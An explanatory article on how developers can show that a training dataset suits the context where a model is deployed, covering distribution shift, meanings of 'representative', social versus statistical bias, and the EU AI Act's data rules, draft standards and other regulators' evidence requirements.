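# How to show that a training dataset is unbiased for the context where a model is used

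## What "biased", "representative" and "context" mean for a dataset

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns to make predictions. Those examples come from particular hospitals, streets, websites and years, but the model is then used on cases from somewhere else, or at least from a later date. A developer may therefore need to show that the examples suit the context where the model is used. Once the data rules of the European Union's AI Act take effect, they will require the makers of some high-risk AI systems to use datasets that are "sufficiently representative" for their purpose and that take account of the setting of use, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page.

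In a model that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous, the photograph is the input and the recorded answer, "harmless" or "cancerous", is the label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to tune the learning process and catch overfitting, in which a model memorises the quirks of its examples, and keep the test data aside for an independent check at the end. The legal definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* follow the same division, but in medicine "validation" often means a test of the finished model, and "external validation" a test on cases from a place that supplied none of the training data. A subgroup is any part of the cases that someone has reason to examine separately, such as patients with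 dark skin or photographs from one make of camera.

The deployment context is the place, people, task, equipment and practices in which the model works, and the target population is all the cases it will encounter there. A dataset has a contextual bias when it differs systematically from that context in a way that matters for the task. An ordinary test score can fail to reveal such a bias, because developers tend to take the test data from the same collection as the training data. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, warn that researchers call a model "generalizable" when it does well on held-out examples from its own dataset, but readers take the word to mean that it will also do well outside that dataset. The computer scientist Kate Saenko, in *Is My Dataset Biased?*, gives the example of a pedestrian detector that is trained on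 pictures of people on the sidewalk and could then miss a jaywalker. The test score would not reveal this problem if all the test pictures also showed people on sidewalks.

### Two ways for places to differ

Write *X* for the input and *Y* for the label. *P*(*X*) is how often each kind of input occurs, and *P*(*Y*|*X*) is how often each label occurs among cases with a given input. Multiplied together they give the full statistical description of a place:

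*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*Y*|*X*) × *P*(*X*)

Two places can therefore differ in either factor, or in both. Input shift (technically, covariate shift) is a change in *P*(*X*) while *P*(*Y*|*X*) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates it with two social media platforms where people write different kinds of posts, but any given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either one. Relationship shift (*Y*|*X* shift, also concept shift or concept drift) is a change in *P*(*Y*|*X*), so the same input implies something different about the outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest change to adapt to, since *P*(*Y*|*X*) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. A third term, label shift, describes the case where an outcome becomes more or less common but looks the same when it occurs.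 This generally changes both *P*(*X*) and *P*(*Y*|*X*).

In the invented example used from here on, a city hospital trains a model to estimate patients' risk of an illness, and a rural clinic then uses the model. Its only input is a blood marker, which is either raised or not.

| Patients | Share of all patients, both places | Ill at the city hospital | Ill at the rural clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
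| Marker raised | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Marker not raised | 80% | 2% | 2% |

This example has no input shift, since a fifth of patients have a raised marker in both places, but it has a large relationship shift among those patients. A harmless local infection that also raises the marker would be enough to cause this shift, though the example doesn't specify a cause.

The definition of relationship shift assumes that both places have cases with the same input. If the clinic treats children and the hospital never does, there is no hospital figure for children to compare with the clinic's, and the usual formulas are undefined. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) proposes a definition that uses optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. It pairs each kind of input in the first place with nearby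 inputs in the second, compares how the labels are distributed within each pair, and averages over the pairs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) builds its definition on the same pairing. Somebody must still decide which inputs count as "nearby", and the size of the shift depends on that decision. For example, it takes medical judgement to decide whether a child is closer to a small adult or to a healthy one.

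### What people mean by "representative"

Most of the history of the word "representative" is in survey statistics. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-planned partial survey could replace a full count. Some members thought the idea dangerous. Kiaer wanted the survey to be an approximate miniature of the population. He compared this to having a small barrel and a very large one. If samples from every part of both show the same mixture, one can study the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy, who retell this history, point out that a perfect miniature is impossible because it would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables, and nobody can check them all.

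Kiaer tried two ways of getting a good sample. One was to select people by an arbitrary rule, such as the first letter of a surname, so that nobody's preferences affected the selection. The other was to use census figures to match the sample to the country on known characteristics. The two methods competed until 1934, when Jerzy Neyman helped to establish random selection and used the word "representative" to describe the sampling method rather than the sample. Under Neyman's approach, a sample's proportions may be quite unlike the population's, provided that the statistician knows each unit's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) extends this to prediction models. Its training sets are drawn from a named finite population by a known random design, and unbiasedness is a property of the whole procedure over repeated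 rounds of sampling and training. This is about the strictest meaning of "unbiased", and most datasets used in machine learning can't meet it because they come from hospital archives or web pages where nobody knows any unit's chance of inclusion.

By the late 1970s, "representative" was used so widely that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on its uses. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six meanings from the first paper: unsupported praise for one's data, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population's variety, and a placeholder for a sampling method described later. (*Statistics and language*, an online statistics text, counts nine across the series.) Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked for these meanings in 108 papers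 that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and in 32 from the computer-vision conference ICCV. Coverage appeared in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, and the miniature in 14% and 31%. About 9% and 6% claimed without support that their data were representative. So a statistician and a machine-learning engineer who both ask for a "representative" dataset may well mean different things.

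Proportional representativeness, the miniature sense, means that the dataset has the same mix of cases as the target population. It is the easiest sense to measure if there is reliable information about that population. For a single numerical variable, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The Wasserstein or earth mover's distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if they were heaps of soil. Most such measures take one variable at a time, so they can miss differences in how variables combine. A dataset can be half men and half women, and half young and half old, exactly like its population, and still contain no old women. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) takes this one-parameter-at-a-time approach under anticipated rules from EASA,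 the EU's aviation safety regulator. In those rules, "representativeness" means sampling according to a prescribed distribution of inputs, and "completeness" is a separate requirement.

Coverage means that the dataset holds enough of every relevant kind of case, whatever the proportions. One measure is the Shannon entropy of the groups,

*C* = −Σ *sᵢ* log *sᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is the share of the dataset that belongs to group *i*. It is highest when all groups are equally large. For data without natural groups, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a geometric alternative: treat each example as an arrow in the space of features, and compute the volume that the arrows span, which grows as they point in more varied directions. Neither number can tell a developer whether there are *enough* cases of a given kind. That depends on how hard the kind is to learn. The geometric measure can also miss a group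 altogether if its members do not look distinct in the chosen features.

An invented example shows how the two aims can conflict. In a packing plant, 99% of the apples are red and 1% are green, and 5% of the red ones and 30% of the green ones have bruises. The plant wants 1,000 labelled photographs to train a bruise detector. A proportional sample has 990 red apples and 10 green ones, of which only about three are bruised. The entropy of its colour distribution is 0.06 (using natural logarithms). A coverage sample with 800 red and 200 green apples raises the entropy to 0.50 and includes about 60 bruised green apples. But 10% of the apples in this sample have bruises, compared with 5.25% in the plant, so a model that learns this rate will predict bruises too often. The plant can correct the overall rate by giving each green apple a weight of 0.05 and each red one a weight of about 1.24, but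 it can only calculate these weights if it knows its true share of green apples.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found the same conflict in American census records. They trained models to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine features, such as age, schooling and weekly hours. They used records for 195,665 Californians and held back a fifth of them for testing in each of five rounds. From the rest they drew samples of 31,306 people. A proportional sample kept the population's shares across 54 combinations of age band, sex and race. A coverage sample favoured people with few close neighbours in the data, so that unusual combinations came up often. On the held-back Californians, models trained on the proportional sample had a mean squared error of 0.7915, compared with 0.7912 for models trained on all the remaining records. Models trained on the coverage sample had an error of 0.8321,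 about 5% higher.

The coverage sample did better on other counts. A measure of how far predicted incomes differ between White and Native American Californians fell from 0.240 to 0.164. That measure ignores people's real incomes, so the fall could mean that the model underestimates a real gap. A second measure, which takes real income into account, also fell, from 0.0017 to 0.0010, but both values are tiny. When the models were applied to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the one trained on the coverage sample was more accurate in 41 of the 50, and its average advantage across all 50 was 4%. Coverage seems to have helped in places with a different mix of people. It would not protect against a relationship shift. If the city hospital in the invented example collected ten times as many patients with raised markers, its model would only estimate the same 40% figure more precisely.

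The remaining sense of "representative" is fitness for a stated purpose. Some epidemiologists hold that a study of causes needs good control of other influences but not a representative sample, while a survey of how common a disease is does need one. Few measures exist for this sense. *One task to rule them all* (2025), a paper on classifying network traffic, defines a dataset as representative for a task if all possible inputs can be divided into regions, each assigned to an example in the dataset, so that copying each example's label across its region gets every case right. The definition captures the idea that examples should stand for the cases around them, but it is less useful as a test because it sets no limit on the shape of the regions and requires perfect accuracy. Perfect accuracy is impossible when the same input can go with either outcome. For example, if the input is a raised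 marker that goes with a 40% chance of illness, no dataset could pass.

### Accurate data about an unfair world

All these senses concern how well data match the world. People also call data "biased" when the match is good but the problem is the world itself. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) separates the two complaints. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it currently is, and it arises from who gets into the data and what is recorded about them. The paper's example is the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend if released before trial. These tools are trained only on people whom judges released, because the others had no chance to reoffend. They are also usually trained on arrests, a proxy for crimes that nobody measured directly. If police are quicker to arrest members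 of one group for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data than it is.

Measuring crime perfectly would remove the statistical bias from arrests, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that what they call societal bias would remain, because crime rates reflect social structures, including how a society defines crime. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) makes a similar distinction using housing. Redlining, the refusal of mortgages and services to neighbourhoods on racial grounds, changed where people live, and an accurate housing record shows the result, which is social bias. If the record is wrong because some groups report their housing less often, the bias is statistical.

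A dispute over life insurance, which Chasalow and Levy take from the historian Dan Bouk, involved both complaints. In the 1880s, American insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two thirds of the standard benefit, citing higher death rates in the 1870 census and other data. Starting in 1884, activists won laws against the practice in several Northern states with two arguments. The first was that death rates from the era of slavery and its aftermath would not necessarily hold for a free population. Today this would be called a claim about distribution shift, and better data could confirm or refute it. The second was that equal treatment is a right regardless of death rates, so mortality data could not settle that argument.

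Statistics alone cannot show that a dataset is free of social bias. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) describes social bias as a gap between the world as it is and the world as it should be, and defining how the world should be requires a moral view. Some disputes about bias are about accuracy, such as whether arrest records are a good measure of crime. In other disputes, a developer can only describe the inequality recorded in the data and decide whether the model should act on it.

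### Unbiased for which population, task and error

Mitchell and colleagues note that in statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, not of data. An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into a figure, and its bias is the difference between its average figure over many samples and the true value. The phrase "an unbiased dataset" is therefore incomplete unless we say which value is being estimated and for whom. In the hospital example, the city's records are a sound basis for estimating illness among the city's own patients, but for the clinic's patients they overstate the risk that comes with a raised marker by a factor of four. Yet the same records are unbiased if the clinic only wants to know how many test kits to order for patients with a raised marker, because the city's figure of 20% is exactly right for that task.

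Naming the population a dataset should represent takes more care than it seems to. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) gives the example of a researcher interested in software projects who samples from a list of public-sector projects in Brazil. A larger sample will resemble the list more closely, but it won't represent projects at private firms any better. A dataset that matched a clinic's patients one year can also stop matching them after the clinic gets a new referral rule or testing machine, so a claim that a dataset matches its population should include a date.

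A claim that a dataset is unbiased also needs a standard of error, because a dataset never exactly matches the context where the model is used. Saenko argues that every dataset is biased in some way, since a finite dataset cannot include every variation in the world. If so, the useful claim is that the remaining difference is too small to matter. Somebody has to say how small that is and which mistakes count, because a missed illness and a false alarm do different harm. A model can also perform very well on average across all patients but badly for a small group.

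Once the claim mentions mistakes, though, it has begun to be about a model. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, want to move the whole question there. They measure, for any performance figure *M*, the gap

*M*(subgroup) − *M*(whole population),

and ask that it stay within a tolerance set in advance by experts in the field. Their case is HAM10000, a standard collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia. By their account lighter skin outnumbers darker skin in it by about 20 to 1, which they judge close to the ratio in the source population, so in the proportional sense the collection might pass. They trained five common image-recognition networks on it and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, 107 of lighter skin and 58 of darker. For one network, ResNet-50, 90% of the lesions it flagged as malignant on lighter skin really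 were malignant, against 48% on darker skin. All five showed a gap in the same direction.

The figures support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. The share of flagged lesions that are malignant falls when a model raises more false alarms, but it also falls when malignant lesions are rarer in the group, even if the model's error rates stay the same. The share of cancers caught is a more direct measure of danger. ResNet-50 caught 89% on lighter skin and 79% on darker skin, but with only 165 images, the difference could not be distinguished from chance. The study does show that a reasonable mix in the training data does not guarantee good performance on a subgroup in another setting.

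A model can also do well in a place that its training data match poorly, if the relationship between input and outcome is the same there and the data cover the inputs the model receives there. Two models trained on the same dataset can make different errors because their designers chose different features or weighted rare cases differently. Evidence about a dataset is available before any model exists, and it can explain a model's failures or indicate where to look for them. Evidence about a model's errors is closer to what patients care about, but it applies only to that model, on the cases and labels used in the test.

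## What laws and standards require, and the claims a developer must support

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, including many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or assist the police. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, changed some of the Act's data rules and delayed them. *The National Law Review* reported that month that the duties for high-risk systems would begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as toys.

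### What Article 10 requires of the data

Article 10(2) covers how providers manage their training, validation and testing data. In the European Commission's consolidated text, point (d) requires them to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. For the blood-marker model, the city hospital would have to write down that "ill" means, say, a diagnosis within a month of the test, and that it treats a raised marker as a sign of this illness. Someone at the rural clinic who read this might point out that a local infection also raises the marker.

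Point (f) requires providers to examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. For example, software may send police patrols to a district, where they make more arrests, and those arrests then go into the next training set. Point (h) requires providers to identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

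Article 10(3) adds requirements for the data themselves, because a provider could do all this carefully and still end up with unsuitable data. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Several datasets can meet these requirements in combination, so the hospital could add records from rural clinics to its own. The Act does not specify which sense of "representative" it means. The reference to a purpose suggests fitness for purpose, but a provider could also defend a proportional sample or one with good coverage. The Commission's short summary of the article, which has no legal force, omits the qualifications and refers to data that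 are "representative, and free of errors", a standard that no real dataset could meet.

Article 10(4) requires datasets to take into account the characteristics of the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to work, to the extent that its purpose requires. For the rural clinic, the geographical setting might include the local infection, and the behavioural setting might include patients' habit of waiting longer before they see a doctor. The functional setting would differ if the clinic used the model to decide who needs a second test and the hospital used it to decide who needs a bed. "Take into account" is a weaker requirement than "match", so a provider might satisfy it with data from elsewhere and a sound correction.

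Both paragraphs depend on the intended purpose, which the provider defines. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the term covers the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company whose data come only from city hospitals can therefore comply more easily by limiting the use described in its instructions to city hospitals, which is often the honest choice. But if the company promises results in every clinic in Europe in its brochure, the data have to suit all those clinics, because sales materials also count.

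Some high-risk systems involve no model training, for instance because experts wrote their rules by hand. For these, Article 10(6) applies the data requirements only to the testing datasets. Providers can still be misled about how well such a system works if they test its rules on the wrong cases.

### Does Article 42(1) presume what the provider should show?

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 42* page, authorities must presume that a system complies with the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) if its provider trained and tested it on data "reflecting" the specific setting of its intended use. This looks circular, because Article 10(4) itself requires data that take the setting into account. To qualify for the presumption, a provider seems to need almost the same proof it would need to show compliance without it.

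The provision makes more sense if "reflecting" is mainly about where the data come from. Suppose a developer trained and tested the blood-marker model on the rural clinic's own records. Without the presumption, the developer might have to list every feature of the clinic that could matter, such as infections and referral habits, and explain how the data account for each. The presumption lets it document the origin of the records instead, which others can check. An authority that doubts the records then has to give a reason, such as a new testing machine that the clinic bought after the data were collected. But the Act does not define "reflecting", and a court could read it more strictly.

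Even on this generous reading, the shortcut covers only Article 10(4), so the developer would still have to show that the clinic's records are sufficiently representative and contain as few errors as possible. Those records can leave out people who never saw a doctor, and they can repeat a local doctor's mistakes. The shortcut also requires both the training and testing data to come from the setting. A model trained at the city hospital and tested on the clinic's patients would not qualify, even if it did very well on the test, and its provider would have to argue directly that it meets Article 10(4). The Commission's summary widens the condition to data "relevant to their intended use", which would cover many more systems, but this summary isn't binding either.

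### Sensitive data for finding bias

To find a bias against an ethnic group, a developer usually has to know who belongs to it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024, working draft) gives an example based on a Dutch audit. A government agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and it uses an AI system to look for students who lie about their address. The system considers only the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. Any of the three could stand in for ethnicity, and the agency can find out only by comparing them with the students' actual ethnicity. Published figures on ethnicity by postcode would probably not be enough, because they describe everyone in a district, not just the students who receive grants.

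EU data-protection law generally prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion, disability or sexual orientation without explicit consent, although it has no such ban for age and gender. The Digital Omnibus deleted the AI Act's old exception, Article 10(5), and put a broader one in its place. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, providers of high-risk systems may use such data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, on six conditions:

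- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

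The new article extends this permission, on the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but the extension does not oblige anyone to look for bias. The conditions protect the people in the data but also limit what a provider can prove with it. Once the provider has deleted the data, it can't repeat its test on the same people a year later, and an outside auditor may be unable to check the original result.

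### The two draft standards

The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them, and its *General FAQ* page promises legal certainty to companies that follow them. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the first such citation, of a standard on quality management, came on 14 October 2026. The two standards that concern data are still drafts.

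One of them, prEN 18284, covers datasets and will define metrics and methods for assessing their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* page. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides by the head of the responsible working group, outlines a version from June 2025. That version had chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, release and maintenance, and one on the use of datasets that dealt especially with keeping test data independent of training data. According to the slides, the group did not try to standardise the old exception for sensitive data because it was a permission rather than a requirement, the committee lacked the knowledge, and nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

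The other draft, prEN 18283, covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias from the design of the algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, describes the draft's subject as including bias "unwanted" by the provider and deployer under their own specification of the system. According to Napolitano, providers must identify groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They choose and justify a metric for each risk, set their error tolerances before testing, and record all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The provider has to show that the system is acceptable. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes.

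Napolitano uses an invented hiring tool to show why the choice of metric matters. A hundred applicants wear blue shoes, and 50 of them are qualified. Another hundred wear red shoes, and 20 of them are qualified. If the tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group, it recommends 40 qualified applicants in blue shoes and 16 in red. Suppose it also recommends 10% of the unqualified people in each group, which adds five in blue and eight in red. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but 40 of the 45 recommended applicants in blue shoes are qualified (89%) and only 16 of the 24 in red (67%), so a recommendation is less reliable for red shoes. The tool also recommends 45% of the applicants in blue shoes and 24% of those in red. No tool can equalise all these figures when the groups differ in how many people are qualified. Since that difference varies between labour markets, a tool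 with the same error rates in two cities can stay within its tolerance in one and exceed it in the other.

The bias standard is further along than the dataset standard. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported a plan to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, before public comment. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development. The bias draft opened for public comment in October, but in August DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* page on the dataset standard listed no published draft.

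### Who should settle the value questions?

Choosing between fairness metrics is partly a moral decision, and critics object to leaving it to standards bodies. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the Act outsources hard normative questions to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. These organisations arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, and if they look for a consensus among groups with opposed interests, they may not find one. The resulting standard could be too vague to be useful or too rigid for the variety of systems and societies it has to cover.

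The draft on bias avoids part of this objection by letting the provider choose the metric and tolerance, but Napolitano objects to giving the provider that choice. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so rejected job applicants cannot find out which kind of fairness the provider chose or what errors it considered acceptable. Most high-risk systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare do not need an external audit before use. Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a provider from adjusting its standard to fit its results, but the provider can still choose a lax tolerance unless an authority rejects its justification.

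The Commission has accepted part of the criticism. Davis and Schmidt report that in its draft decision of January 2025, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, and limited borrowing from international standards that may conflict with the Act. They welcome the change but do not think it settles whether these bodies can or should answer such questions. They also concede that criticising the arrangement is easier than finding a better one.

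In a separate dispute about secrecy, Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of the process, according to the European Commission's reply. In April 2026 the Ombudsman acknowledged efforts to include more people in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Ombudsman also noted the complainant's claim that the public could not see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership. The case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026) gives the outcome of 25 November as no maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman nevertheless announced that it had asked the Commission to be more open.

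The public comment stage for draft standards is open to all national members and stakeholders, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Under an exceptional fast track described in the same notice, if the vote at that stage is positive, the standards bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version of the standard. A sound objection to the tolerances in the draft on bias could then miss the first edition. If the draft fails the vote, the objection could still be considered before the first edition. The draft quality management standard failed at this stage in January 2026, after 1,288 comments, and the committee reviewed them all before a final vote, according to ETUC and CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* page.

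### What other regulators accept as proof

Article 10 does not apply to aviation, because the Act exempts products under certain sectoral laws from most of its provisions. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, is preparing its own rules. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* describes several of their objectives, each identified by a code. Under DA-04, applicants specify quality requirements for their training, validation and test data, including representativeness, completeness and a traceable origin. Under DM-07-2, they are expected to test statistically whether operating parameters, such as an aircraft's altitude, follow the prescribed distribution. Under DM-08, they confirm that the test data cover the full range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. LM-16 adds checks on pairs of parameters.

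EASA sets no numerical limit for representativeness. The paper proposes its own scale for one measure of the difference between distributions, where a value below 0.05 is excellent and 0.5 or more is a failure, but only as engineering guidance. The result also depends on the target distribution the data are compared with. Developers should derive this target from real-world data if they have any, and otherwise from simulations, physical assumptions or, as a last resort, expert knowledge and existing standards. In that last case, a perfect match shows only that the data fit what the experts expect.

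In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they collected their data, how they established the correct answers, and how well the data represent the device's intended patients. It gives most weight to tests of the finished device, which should use data independent of the development data. Manufacturers should report results for relevant subgroups as well as overall. The FDA also warns that data from other countries can be misleading if patients or medical practice there differ from those in the United States. These are recommendations, and FDA reviewers judge the evidence for each device.

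Australia's technical standard for AI in government is more general. In *Statement 19*, Criterion 67 says that agencies "must" measure how representative their dataset is, but it prescribes no measure or pass mark. Agencies should consider whether the dataset represents the true population relevant to the system's purpose, and how characteristics combine, since a person from a linguistic minority may also have a disability. Criterion 68 requires agencies to keep training data separate from validation and test data. Criterion 69 suggests ways to manage bias, including keeping sensitive attributes in the test data so that an agency can evaluate bias. The EU's Article 4a, by contrast, requires such attributes to be deleted eventually.

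| Rules | Status | What counts as evidence | Who decides how good is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 42(1) | Law, with delayed application | Records of data management, suitable properties of the datasets, and data from the setting of use | The provider at first, then authorities and courts |
| prEN 18283 | Draft | Tests of data and outputs against tolerances fixed beforehand | The provider, who must justify the choice |
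| EASA's anticipated rules | In preparation | Statistical fit to a prescribed distribution, and coverage of conditions | The applicant proposes, and EASA assesses |
| FDA draft guidance | Non-binding | Independent tests on suitable patients, with results by subgroup | FDA reviewers, for each device |
| Australia, Criterion 67 | Mandatory for agencies | A measurement of representativeness, by any method | The agency |

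These rules accept quite different things as proof. EASA's distribution tests check only the inputs, so a dataset could pass them even if its labels are wrong. The FDA's reviewers could accept a device trained on data from an unrepresentative mix of hospitals if it performs well on the patients it is meant for.

### Assurance arguments and dataset documentation

Safety engineers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance argument, which begins with a claim about a system in a stated context. They split the claim into narrower ones that would together establish it, and continue until a test result or a document can support each of them. They also write down their assumptions. For example, "these records suit the rural clinic" might depend on the claim that the clinic's blood tests give the same readings as the hospital's. The evidence would be a trial in which both laboratories test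 the same samples. If nobody has run the trial, readers can see that the claim lacks support.

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building such arguments for machine learning. Its six stages run from the safety requirements of the whole system to the deployment of the model. In the data stage, developers write requirements under four headings. Relevance is how well the data match the intended operating environment, and completeness is whether they include its important variations. Accuracy concerns measurements and labels, and balance concerns the number of examples of each kind. For a car that detects pedestrians, developers might exclude photographs taken from rooftops as irrelevant and require images of pedestrians partly hidden by parked vehicles for completeness. They then argue that data meeting these requirements would allow a model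 to meet its safety requirements, and that their own data qualify. They also set aside verification data that the model's builders do not see.

AMLAS ties each data requirement to a hazard in a particular setting, which a general representativeness score does not do. But it doesn't specify how much data is enough, so someone still has to justify a figure such as 500 examples of partly hidden pedestrians. An argument can also fail, even if all its claims are true, because its author left out one that was needed. For example, if nobody at the city hospital has heard of the rural infection, it will be missing from the diagram.

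Dataset documentation can help people notice such omissions. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposes that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about why and how its creators made it, what it contains, and which uses suit it. One question is whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative and how the creators verified this. STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published 29 recommendations in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Some are for dataset creators and cover what to document, including who is missing and why. The rest are for developers, who should identify the groups of patients who may be at risk of harm in the particular setting and check how the model performs for them. The setting matters because the patients most at risk may differ between countries.

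A datasheet is mostly the dataset creators' own account. It can reveal that all the records came from one hospital, which may be enough to rule out a use. But it cannot show that the dataset suits a clinic the creators didn't know about, because that also requires information about the clinic.

### The five claims

No law or standard divides the subject in exactly this way, but between them they require support for five claims:

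1. The developer has described the deployment context, including the people, place, period, equipment and decision involved.
2. The dataset's inputs match those in the deployment context, or cover them well enough for the task.
3. Labels and measurements mean the same in the dataset and in the deployment context.
4. A model trained on the data makes errors that are acceptable for each group affected.
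5. All this stays true for as long as the model is in use.

In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined whether experts can check requirements like these. They took two checklists for governments that buy AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum, and sorted the requirements into those that experts can check now, those that need new technical methods, and those that also need other disciplines. They assumed that enough qualified experts were available, so the limits they found are limits of method.

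The first claim matters most because the others refer to it. An assessor can compare "for adults at this clinic in 2027, to decide who needs a second blood test" with the data, but "for use in primary care" is too vague to test. The Act's rules on intended purpose and assumptions require part of this description of the model's use, and a datasheet provides the matching description of the dataset. An assessor can check much of the claim by reading the documents and visiting the clinic.

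For the second claim, Shen and colleagues found that experts can measure an imbalance between groups if the records include each person's group. It is harder to tell whether a dataset from one place will suit another. For example, driving data from one city might suit similar cities, but they knew of no agreed statistics for testing this. With photographs, it is also unclear what to compare. A list of places and camera types may be enough, or the relevant differences may be in the pixels.

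The third claim requires that the label refer to the same thing in both places and that there be no relationship shift between them. Experts can check how often annotators agree and search for mislabelled examples, but annotators can agree on a definition that does not fit the clinic. Shen and colleagues also mention health-care algorithms that accurately predict the cost of care and then use it to measure how ill people are, even though some groups receive less care for the same illness. Checking the cost figures alone would not reveal this mistake, so someone has to ask what the figures represent.

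The fourth claim is about a model's errors. Shen and colleagues point out that data quality scores are poorly connected to results. Nobody could tell them what a given rate of disagreement between annotators implies for a self-driving car trained on the labels. A developer therefore has to measure the model's errors directly, on cases from the place where it will be used and with enough people from each group. The bias profile in the draft standard and the FDA's subgroup results are both evidence of this kind.

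Developers can only gather evidence for the fifth claim over time. The AI Act requires providers to review experience with their systems after sale, and Australia's standard allows agencies to refresh their datasets when performance declines. Shen and colleagues consider a measure relatively easy to monitor once someone has chosen it. They list as an unsolved problem how to tell changes that matter, such as a new generation of cars that accelerate faster, from changes that don't, such as a new fashion in car colours.

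Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. In the blood-marker example, the developer can describe the clinic perfectly, and raised markers are equally common in both places, so the first two claims hold. The third fails because a raised marker means a much lower risk of illness at the clinic. A test on the clinic's own patients could still support the fourth claim by showing that the model's errors are tolerable there, perhaps because a false alarm leads only to a cheap second test. The third claim would still be false, and the clinic would have to check again if it began to use the model for a more serious decision.

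## What mathematics says can be shown, and from which data

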